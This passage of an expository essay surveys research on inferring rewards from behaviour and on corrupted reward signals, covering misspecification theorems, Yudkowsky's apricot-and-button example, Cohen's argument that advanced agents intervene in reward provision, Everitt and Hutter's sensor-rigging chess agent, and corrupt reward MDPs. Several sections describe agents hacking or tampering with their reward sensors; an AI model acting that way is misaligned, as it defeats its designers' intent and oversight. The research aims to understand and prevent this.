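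The optimality model tolerates no error (Theorem 58). Even when the agent is optimal, the model generally does not determine the full ranking of policies. It can determine the best policies if the agent shows every optimal action, but each pattern of behaviour then corresponds to exactly one set of best policies, so an agent that produced any other pattern would lead the observer to the wrong set.

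The observer can also be wrong about the agent's discount factor. Suppose an optimal agent with γ = 0.7 takes a reward of 1 now over a prize worth 1.5 in two steps, because the prize is worth only 0.735 to it now. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the prize itself is worth less than about 1.23. This error may be common, since all three models discount exponentially, while many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically.

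Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one (Theorems 73 and 74). This follows from their theorems on transfer, because two rewards can both fit the behaviour under the wrong assumption yet be almost opposites in the real environment, and the true reward can't be close to both. Both results, like the transfer theorems, allow for rewards of any size. The proof for wrong transition probabilities also needs rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply if the observer can rule those out.

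### Small deviations in behaviour

A model that always predicts almost the right policy can still lead to a reward that is far from the true one, as Section 7.2 of Skalse and Abate's paper shows. Theorem 71 states that such a model is safe exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to noticeably different policies. Theorem 72 shows that no continuous model has this property, where continuous means that a small change in the reward produces only a small change in behaviour. Both noisy models are continuous, so neither has the property.

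The proof uses agents whose rewards are too small to affect their choices much. For example, suppose there are two Boltzmann-rational agents with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and one earns 0.01 for staying in B while the other loses 0.01. Their rewards are exact opposites, at the maximum distance of 1, but the first stays in B 50.5% of the time and the second 49.8%. A tiny error in the model, or in the observer's estimate of these frequencies, is enough to make the observer mistake one agent for the other.

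Theorem 84 shows that excluding rewards with such small numbers isn't enough. Adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards makes all the numbers large without changing either agent's behaviour. The observer would at least have to rule out agents that are nearly indifferent between policies, however large the numbers in their rewards.

These are worst cases, and observers rarely want to study an agent that is nearly indifferent to everything. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues with many models of human irrationality. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. So better models of human behaviour can be worth having, even though no general theorem guarantees that a small improvement will produce a better inferred reward.

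### Acting on a false map

An agent can plan perfectly and still mislead an observer if it is wrong about the world. Suppose the agent in A wants to be in B but believes that the controls in A are reversed. It presses "stay" repeatedly and never leaves. An observer who knows how the controls work, and assumes that the agent does too, will infer that the agent likes A at least as much as B.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study this problem for a person who compares short recordings of a robot. The person wants the robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible, so the reward is large at the treasure and −1 for every step. In recording A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In recording B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot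 leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

What a machine learns from this choice depends on how it assumes the person scored the recordings. Marklund and Van Roy compare three possibilities.

| Score | What the person adds up | Role of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards within the recording | None |
| Cumulative advantage | How much worse each action is than the best one available | Assumes that the person's beliefs are correct |
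| Bootstrapped return | The rewards within the recording, plus the value the person expects from its last state onward | Allows the person's beliefs to be wrong |

The partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so a machine that assumes people choose by partial return would predict that everyone prefers A. If someone with a correct map preferred B because the robot makes progress, the machine could account for that only by placing extra rewards along the route. A machine that assumes cumulative advantage and has a correct map calculates that moving left is a poor way to reach the treasure. To fit the preference for A, it infers a large reward on the left that the person never had in mind.

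A machine that assumes bootstrapped return can instead jointly fit a reward r, which represents the person's goals, and a value function V, which represents what the person expects to happen. The mistaken belief about the grid then appears as a high V at the left edge and leaves r unchanged. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, this method recovered the reward even though the simulated person's beliefs were wrong.

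The two functions can be separated because V counts only once, at the end. A recording of a single state s, with no steps, has the score V(s). A recording of one action a, leading from s to s′, has the score r(s,a) + V(s′). Comparing recordings with different lengths, beginnings and endings therefore shows how much of each score comes from the steps and how much from the expected future.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any r and V that match all the person's preferences between recordings give a reward that correctly ranks complete futures. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over complete futures. It also assumes that the person prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that the starting point of that imagined future has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. A person who believes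 that some mistakes are permanent, such as falling into a pit with no way out, would violate the last assumption.

### Treating means as ends

If people's choices reflect what they expect, a machine that ignores their expectations will mistake means for ends. This can happen even when all their expectations are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

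Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding useful steps as well as goals can be disastrous, even though it encourages the machine to proceed as a person would. Their example has only three states. The first is a waiting state with a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The agent then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can remain or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M, but the agent returns from it directly to the waiting state. The agent's aim is to maximise its average reward per step.

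With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on needs 102 steps per round on average: 100 waiting, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 per round, or 0.97 per step. The worst possible policy, going to the intermediate state and staying there, earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the machine's reward is 95% true reward and 5% value, where the value of a state is how much better it is to be there than in the waiting state. The intermediate state has a value of about 97, because the goal is one step away. Its reward under the mixture is therefore 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9.

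| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Remain in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Always try to move on | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Remain in the intermediate state | −1 | 3.90 |

A machine that maximises the mixture will follow the worst possible policy. With these numbers, a mixture in which value makes up just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

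The error does so much harm in this world because the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay indefinitely in a valuable but unrewarding state. Potential shaping with the value function as the potential also rewards the agent for reaching the intermediate state, but it does no harm because it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves. In the mixture, the agent collects the reward again at every step it remains.

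A standard reward-learning method can make this error to the greatest possible extent. Suppose a person compares pairs of single steps that begin in the same state, and scores each step by its bootstrapped return. The reward of the shared first state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the value of the state where each step ends. A method that assumes partial return attributes this value to immediate reward. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, the resulting machine follows the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

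Marklund and colleagues point to a likely instance in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a reward learned from people's judgements. The agent needed to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely instead of going on. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for success only once, but it could stay on the ladder without limit. The example fits the theorem only loosely, because the learned reward was probably not an exact mixture of reward and value.

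### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has too little information to infer both its beliefs and its preferences. In the two-state world, there are nine unknowns: four rewards, a discount factor, and the agent's four beliefs about the chance of ending up in B, one for each pair of state and action. The agent's choice frequencies supply only two numbers. Rawat and Rust survey the assumptions that economists and computer scientists use to make up for the missing information.

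The most common assumption about people's beliefs is rational expectations, which means that their beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. The observer can then infer the reward with the methods for a known environment. But someone who acts on false beliefs will appear to have different goals from their real ones.

One can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. In 2025 Anderson and colleagues studied how professional tennis players choose where to aim their serves. They assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred how each server believed the serve's direction affects the chance of winning. The method also restricts the form these beliefs can take. If a server was saving energy or trying to entertain the crowd, a researcher using this method would mistake those aims for false beliefs about tennis.

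Lee and colleagues (2026) study readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next one. A reader may continue because they enjoy the current episode or because they expect the story to improve. Those expectations are hard to specify, so Lee and colleagues substitute the episodes that actually followed, which in effect assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. They also assume that giving up the story is worth exactly zero, both at that moment and ever after, and this assumption lets them identify present enjoyment separately from anticipation. If readers hate to leave a story unfinished, the method will overestimate how much they enjoy the episodes they go on to read.

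## Is a reward signal about a sensation or about its cause?

An agent that has to interpret its own reward signal can observe the world only through its sensors and the rewards it receives. In this case, the true reward is whatever the designer meant the signal to measure.

In *Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose task is to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera. Whenever a person watching the plate sees an apricot on it, they press a button that sends the agent a reward of 1. The agent could explain its rewards in at least four ways.

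| What the agent does | Apricot on the plate? | Looks like an apricot? | Button pressed? | Reward channel reads 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a real apricot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the plate empty | No | No | No | No |
| Serves a wax apricot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presses the button itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feeds a 1 into the wire | No | No | No | Yes |

If the agent can only serve apricots or leave the plate empty during training, all four explanations fit every reward it receives. They predict different rewards only once the agent can do one of the other three things. The designer intended only one way to earn the reward, but a more capable agent has others, and some may be easier.

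### Causal and sensory goals

A goal can be about a strawberry or about a camera's image of one. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows a machine various objects and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The machine receives only pixels from a webcam. The teacher is labelling the objects that cause the pixels, but the labels fit equally well if the concept is defined by the pixels themselves. A machine that learns this sensory concept can satisfy its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam instead of finding a real one.

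Having a wiser judge score the images would not solve this problem. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner (2019) imagines a reward function that gives each camera image the score a moral and intelligent person would give it after long thought. Even this person could not score a completely black image, because its value depends on what is happening in the dark.

Suppose the agent needs three steps to serve a real apricot but only one to serve a wax copy that looks the same. It receives a reward of 1 for every step at which the image shows an apricot and 0 when it shows an empty plate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wax apricot is worth 9 and the real one about 7.3. Any other positive reward for the apricot image would also favour the wax copy, and a reward of zero or less would give the agent no reason to serve either.

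Turner concludes that nobody can tell whether such a reward function will lead to good behaviour without examining the environment. Rohin Shah, summarising the argument, gives the example of an agent that should gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for seeing blue might work well if it can only move blocks, but if it also has a brush and blue paint, it could earn the reward by painting things blue instead.

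The difficulty disappears if the agent can observe the complete state of the world, at least when there are finitely many states and no randomness, because some reward function then makes only the desired behaviour optimal. Judging a whole sequence of images can also help, since a person who saw the agent mould the wax would know the apricot was fake.

### A toy problem

Yudkowsky also proposes a test for methods that are supposed to give an agent a causal goal. The environment has hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ, and the designer wants E₁ to be 1, meaning that an apricot is on the plate. At each step, the agent receives a percept S, which represents the camera image and is a complicated function of the hidden variables. It also receives a reward R, which depends on the hidden variables and on its action A. The action affects the hidden variables at the next step.

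During training, the designer restricts the agent's actions, for example by clipping every number in them to between 0 and 0.5. Within this range, only the first m hidden variables change. The rest stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁.

For example, let E₂ be 1 when a wax apricot is on the plate and E₃ be 1 when the agent is holding down the button. R is 1 if any of the three variables is 1, but the agent needs an action above 0.5 to change E₂ or E₃. In training, R is therefore 1 exactly when a real apricot is present, and a million more steps would not reveal the other ways to get the reward.

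The correlation can break as soon as the designer lifts the restriction. Suppose the agent can keep a real apricot on the plate 20% of the time but can hold the button down all the time. Switching to the button raises its average reward from 0.2 to 1 and leaves the designer with no apricots. Yudkowsky expects current training methods to produce this switch.

Two further conditions prevent a method from passing the test too easily. The agent must become better at producing apricots as its range of action grows, which rules out turning off its learning after training. It must also become able to interfere with S, for example by putting a screen in front of the camera. If some part of S always matched E₁, an agent whose goal concerned only that part would still produce apricots, and the designer could mistake its sensory goal for a causal one.

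### Identifying the cause or learning not to tamper

One approach Yudkowsky suggests is to have the agent identify the hidden cause. The designer could assume that the environment is structured as a Bayesian network, a type of causal model for which statisticians already have methods for inferring hidden causes. The agent would first watch without disturbing the signals until it had identified E₁. It would then have to keep pursuing E₁ after it gained the power to break the link between E₁ and R.

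Passive observation can't single out E₁ in the concrete version, where E₂ and E₃ never change during training. The designer could put a wax apricot on the plate without pressing the button, which would show that looking like an apricot is not enough for a reward. But the agent could still explain every reward by the button.

The other approach is to teach the agent not to tamper. The designer repeatedly widens the agent's range of action, each time opening up a new and easier way to get R without producing an apricot. In the early rounds, the designer uses a second signal, Q, to tell the agent when it has gotten R this way. The designer then turns Q off and keeps widening the range, hoping the agent has learned a general rule against tampering. Q can't serve as a permanent safeguard, because the agent will eventually be able to interfere with it too.

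Yudkowsky considers this second approach closer to something researchers could try with existing tools, but suspects it would only train the agent to avoid one kind of interference. If a stranger started pressing the button, an agent that had identified apricots as its goal should keep fetching them, while one that had only learned not to touch the button might have no reason to.

### When the agent runs its own experiment

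An agent could also test what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this would make matters worse. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

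The agent can model its reward as the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or as the number the camera sees, the proximal model. Both fit all its past rewards. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal model. It can't reject the proximal model this way as long as every reward comes through the camera. An agent that then maximises reward under the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees.

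The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and that it plans rationally, running tests when the information justifies the resources they use. It also assumes that a test requiring few resources is available, and that the agent does not initially consider the distal model far more plausible. Finally, the agent must be able to gain control of the reward to act on what it learns.

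Cohen thinks a chess program would fail one of these conditions, because the idea that it earns reward for winning at chess is much simpler than the idea that it is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and sends it rewards. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires.

Someone could try to correct the agent by pressing another button whenever a reward is wrong, which would serve the same purpose as Q. But the agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses that button. This model is only slightly more complicated than the original proximal model. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether many such corrections could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

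The paper test shows where the number comes from, but not what the designer meant by it. A person who holds a thermometer over a candle learns what moves the mercury, but can still want to know the room's temperature. An agent could respond to its reward in the same way if it treated the reward as evidence about something else, which it would need some way to represent.

### The pointers problem

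*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this is difficult because people value hidden variables in their own models of the world. People care about friends and trees, whose existence and properties they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about how these things really are. Someone whose friend has disappeared wants the friend to be alive and well, which is different from wanting to believe it.

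Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent with a causal model of the world. Some of the model's variables, X, are observable, but most are hidden. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where u measures how good a state of the world is for the agent. It calculates this expectation with its own model and may never learn the actual value of u(X). For example, a person might pay to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, the person might never find out, but would still not have got what they wanted.

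A machine that wants to help this person must work out what corresponds to X in the real world or in its own model. In some cases nothing does, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth considers several ways for the machine to learn what the person values without solving this problem:

- It could show the person pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The person would give a low rank to worlds with pictures of mass graves but would not notice hidden killings elsewhere, so the machine might learn to keep mass killings out of the news.
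- It could describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. But the person's model may be inaccurate or have no place for the action, as a premodern thinker's model might have had no place for genetic engineering.
- It could study the person's choices. These reveal nothing about how much the person values the happiness of people whom the choices don't affect, just as a farmer's choices don't reveal a liking for sunny days.

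If the machine adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts the person's mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that the person cares about.

Some readers replied that learning there are no ghosts would do little harm, since most of a person's other values would be unaffected. This is a good answer if ghosts are a minor concern, but it is less helpful for someone who justifies honesty and hard work by the need to please dead ancestors, and who would not trust their own first reaction to the news.

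Another objection is that the post combines two problems: whether a human concept corresponds to anything in the machine's model, and how to build a signal that directs the machine to that concept. The apricot example involves only the second, since the agent may fully understand what an apricot is and still pursue the button.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *The Pointers Problem*, considers the question important but not very new. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already asked how a single agent should carry its utility function over to a new model of the world. De Blanc proposes building a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and valuing each new state by the old states it maps to. Suppose an agent values apricots at 1 and everything else at 0, and then learns of hybrids between apricots and plums. If φ maps a hybrid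 to an apricot with probability 0.7, the hybrid is worth 0.7.

The agent chooses the map φ that gives the least error when it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. This procedure returns a best available map even when every map is poor, as might happen if the old model was full of things that don't exist.

Kosoy mainly criticizes Wentworth for treating a person's model as fixed, although people learn. In Kosoy's alternative, a person starts with a loose outline of the world that includes the things they care about but leaves open much of how those things behave. Every detailed theory the person might come to believe has a map from its states to the outline, which determines each state's value. The person can then pursue hidden variables without knowing in advance which theory is right. But the outline never changes,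 so it must be loose enough to fit whatever the person discovers.

### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a partial answer to the pointers problem. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so anyone who knew its value could learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Under these conditions, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine her variable.

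Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because it contains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets these conditions in a gas at equilibrium, because two distant regions have the same temperature and their detailed states are otherwise independent. An apricot and a good wax copy look the same from every side, so two photographs could not show which is on the plate. A bite from either half could show this, although Alice's variable would also have to include anything else the halves share, such as ripeness. By contrast, no pair of observations determines whether a ghost is happy.

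The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately true. But it guarantees only that a translation exists, so Alice would still have to find it and get Bob to act on it.

### Reward as evidence about one's own values

People also receive something like a reward signal, in the form of pleasure and disgust. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that people treat these signals as evidence about their own values. They start from the way people sometimes say they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it, which suggests they had a mistaken belief about their values. No one can learn what to value from facts about the outside world alone, so such beliefs need another source of evidence, which Wentworth and Lorell suggest is reward.

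They illustrate this with a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. The person then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Someone explains that they are very healthy. This produces no immediate pleasure, but the person already values health and so thinks better of the dish. Finally, the person reflects that the disgust may have come from people's automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, and so partly reverses the judgement based on that disgust.

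This last step is called explaining away. Evidence for one cause becomes weaker when another cause could have produced it. Suppose that a person starts with a probability of 0.6 that they value a food. They would feel disgust with probability 0.8 if they did not value it, and 0.2 if they did. After they feel disgust, the probability that they value the food falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

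Now suppose that a hard-wired aversion would independently cause disgust with probability 0.9, whatever the person's values. A person who values the food avoids disgust only if neither cause produces it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. They therefore feel disgust with probability 0.92. For someone who does not value the food, the figure is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. After feeling disgust, the person should believe that they value the food with probability

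(0.6 × 0.92) / (0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 0.58

The person now learns almost nothing from feeling disgust, because they would probably have felt it anyway. But if they felt none, the probability would rise to 0.86 with or without the aversion, since the aversion can only add disgust.

The calculation depends on knowing how strong the aversion is. If the person felt disgust at every kind of insect, they could conclude that an aversion is hiding their real values or that they don't value insects as food. To choose between these explanations, they would need other evidence, such as how they felt when they ate the dish without knowing what was in it.

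### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already formalised this idea for artificial agents in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent assigns a probability to each utility function that its designer might have, and uses its rewards to update these probabilities. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent will still tamper with its reward if it assumes that every reward is accurate.

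In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent is unsure whether its designer wants it to lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent should prefer the neutral position, because losing is worth −1/3 on average. But if it loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1, it will conclude that the designer wanted it to lose, because only the second utility function gives 1 for a loss. The agent can foresee this conclusion, so it values the plan at 1 and carries it out.

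Everitt and Hutter prevent the agent from rigging its sensor by restricting which actions it may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the designer would give, according to its current beliefs about the designer's utility function. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions assign the same probability to each reward. After a loss with an intact sensor, both predictions assign a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the first prediction assigns that reward a probability of 1 while the second still assigns it 1/3, so the agent may not rig the sensor.

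With this restriction, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, though it can still learn from the rewards it receives. Similarly, a person learns whether there is milk in the fridge by looking, not by deciding to look. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of each permitted action then depends only on the states it might lead to and on the agent's current beliefs about the designer's utility function, so the agent gains nothing by changing the signal.

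In a test in a simulated world with 20 states, some with faulty sensors, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state whose sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors.

The theorem applies only to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not to longer sequences of actions. It also requires the agent's two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter met this requirement in the simulation by using two states in which they knew the sensor was working. The restriction removes the incentive to tamper but does not protect the agent from signals that are wrong by accident.

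### Reward as a training signal

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, sees reward as the signal that trains people's values over their lifetimes. On this view, disgust changes how good or bad a food seems to someone, rather than informing them about a value they already had.

The simplest version of this view gives a different result in the disgust example. If a learner values a food at 0.6 and moves its valuation one fifth of the way towards each new reward, a disgust signal of −1 lowers the valuation to 0.28. This happens whether or not the learner knows about the hard-wired aversion, because the calculation doesn't include the cause of the signal.

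Byrnes's richer account can explain why people override their disgust, because it distinguishes how good a thing seems from how good it seems to be a person who pursues that thing. Someone might find larvae disgusting but like the idea of being an adventurous eater. They might then call the disgust a mere reflex without having discovered anything about their values. Wentworth and Lorell respond that their account can accommodate this, since a person can hold separate beliefs about the value of eating larvae and of being someone who eats them.

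The two accounts lead to different predictions about a person who learns that their disgust comes from a hard-wired aversion but feels no differently about being someone who eats insects. Under Wentworth and Lorell's account, this knowledge should be enough to make the person think better of the food. If the override comes only from how the person feels about being someone who eats insects, the knowledge should make no difference.

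### Is there a true reward to find?

If reward is evidence about a person's values, those values must be something the person can be right or wrong about. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compare them to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that the scratch will be there later. Treating the images as views of one object makes them much easier to describe and predict.

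Wentworth and Lorell define a person's values in a similar way. The values exist to the extent that a consistent set of values can compactly describe the person's reward signals. Both accept that this is an empirical claim, and that if people's reward signals had no such description, there would be no values to find.

The definition distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about those values. When people have children, for example, their bodies may start to produce different rewards, and the simplest description is that their values have changed. But someone who has always wanted power may discover that they hate mistreating others to get it. If they would have hated doing so at any earlier time, only their belief about their values has changed.

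One view treats a drug rush as interference with the signal, just as viewers who see half of a television screen turn blue assume the television has broken, not that the object on screen has changed. Byrnes disagrees, because some people who enjoy a drug say they value it, while others say it is hijacking their brains. Byrnes argues that how each person feels about being someone who takes the drug explains this difference and determines which signals they call unreliable.

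Preferring the shorter explanation may not settle this disagreement, because "this person values comfort and the drug" and "this person values comfort, and the drug interferes with the signal" are almost equally short and can describe the same rewards. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simple explanations failed to identify the right pair of planner and reward for an agent.

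Another commenter raised the case of rats that dislike very salty water until their bodies run short of salt, and then like it. The commenter preferred to say that the rats had valued a stable internal balance all along, rather than that their values had changed. Wentworth and Lorell would choose whichever description compresses the rewards better.

Byrnes also questioned the word "real". Complete knowledge of the physical world would settle any question about a real object, and complete knowledge of the books might settle a question about Harry Potter. But some uncertainty about a person's values might remain whatever anyone observed. The reply was that this can also be true of useful scientific quantities. In a simple statistical model of a gas, temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities are spread. Someone who knew the exact velocity of every particle in a sample of 100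 would still be uncertain about the temperature by about 8%, and nothing else in the model could reduce this uncertainty.

A further objection concerns a person who loses all feelings of reward but receives a device that can restore them or create new ones. The person would probably use their remembered values to decide which feelings to restore. Those values would then determine the rewards, so the rewards could hardly be their source. A reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side compares this to a company that loses its main database and rebuilds it from a temporary copy. The database is still the authoritative record in normal operation, even if the company once has to restore it from the copy.

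One reader asked why the account leaves out the author of the rewards, which for humans would be evolution. The reply was that a person's values are whatever their reward signals represent, even if evolution "intended" something else. This definition doesn't work for the apricot agent. If wax apricots and button presses also earned it rewards, the most compact description of those rewards might not mention apricots, but the person who installed the button would still have wanted an apricot on the plate.

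## Can an agent learn the true reward from a signal that may be wrong?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduces the corrupt reward MDP, an MDP in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward. The true reward is what the designer meant the signal to report. The paper illustrates this with a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward whatever is happening.

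Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, which turns the true reward into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

In the shower, C_s turns every value into 1. In a room where the sensor works, C_s leaves the value unchanged. The robot observes its room and R̂, but never R or C_s.

The same model covers mistakes in reward design. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. The score is the observed reward, but if the designer cared about finishing the race, the true reward in the lagoon is 0.

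Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an optimal agent would if it knew R and C from the start.

### Errors that average out

Many kinds of error in a reward signal do little harm. Suppose a sensor reports either 0 or 1 and is wrong at random 20% of the time. A true reward of 1 then averages 0.8, and a true reward of 0 averages 0.2. An agent that knows the error rate can count each reported 1 as 1.33 and each reported 0 as −0.33, which gives the correct averages of 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) credits the general form of this correction to Wang and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that an estimate of how the signal is corrupted is enough to construct an unbiased reward. The 2026 paper applies the idea to a vision model that judges whether a software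 agent has completed its task.

Random errors can be tolerable even without correction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses training in which, with probability p, an error reverses all the test scores for a group of answers. On average, this multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2p, so with p = 0.2 the signal is 60% as strong but points the same way. This result depends on how the errors arise and does not hold for faulty verifiers in general.

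*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace a portion of the reward samples with any values. The other samples still come from the true distribution, so an agent that keeps returning to a state will get some accurate ones. The robot in the shower never gets an accurate sample, because the sensor reports 1 on every visit, and averaging over more visits still gives 1.

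### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. It might be in a world where the shower reading is wrong and the kitchen reading is right. If that world has true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s in each state s, its mirror world has true reward 1 − R(s) and corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), which undoes the change in reward before applying C_s. The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original world.

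| Room | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the kitchen collects 80 in the first world and 20 in the mirror world. One that stays in the shower collects 0 and 100, and one that splits its time equally between the two collects 40 and 60. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its two totals always add up to 100. The best possible totals are 80 and 100, so its two losses add up to 80, and it must lose at least 40 in one of the worlds.

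The general proof follows the same steps. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in some world over t steps. The largest total in the mirror world is t − m. A policy that collects G in the first world collects t − G in the mirror world, so it loses M − G in one and G − m in the other. These losses add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of that. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between M and m gives Theorem 11: if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted this theorem to agents with unknown biases.

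More experience does not help, because every sequence of observations is equally probable in a world and its mirror. A robot that starts out 90% confident that it is in one world rather than its mirror will still be 90% confident after a million days. As with the rewards that fit one agent's policy, only an assumption or a different kind of evidence can tell the two worlds apart.

Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They therefore ask which restrictions would be enough for learning.

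### A few corrupt states are enough to mislead

The first restriction limits the corruption by assuming the agent knows that certain states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where its designers built it, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but the shower and lagoon examples both violate that assumption.

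They also make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are common too. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

Theorem 16 shows that two natural agents can still do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximises the true reward's expected value.

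To see why, suppose there are ten risky rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The first agent settles in the room that reads 1. The second visits every room, works out which one probably has the highest true reward, and settles there. But whichever room an agent chooses, the same readings could come from a world in which that room's true reward is 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this world because only two of its rooms are corrupt. The agent then earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. With n risky states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n. Adding safe rooms doesn't change this, because their rewards give no information about the risky ones.

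This is a worst case. The second agent does as well as possible on average if its initial beliefs correctly describe how often and where sensors fail. The theorem matters when nobody can confirm that those beliefs are correct, because the agent can never correct them from the readings.

### Reports from other places

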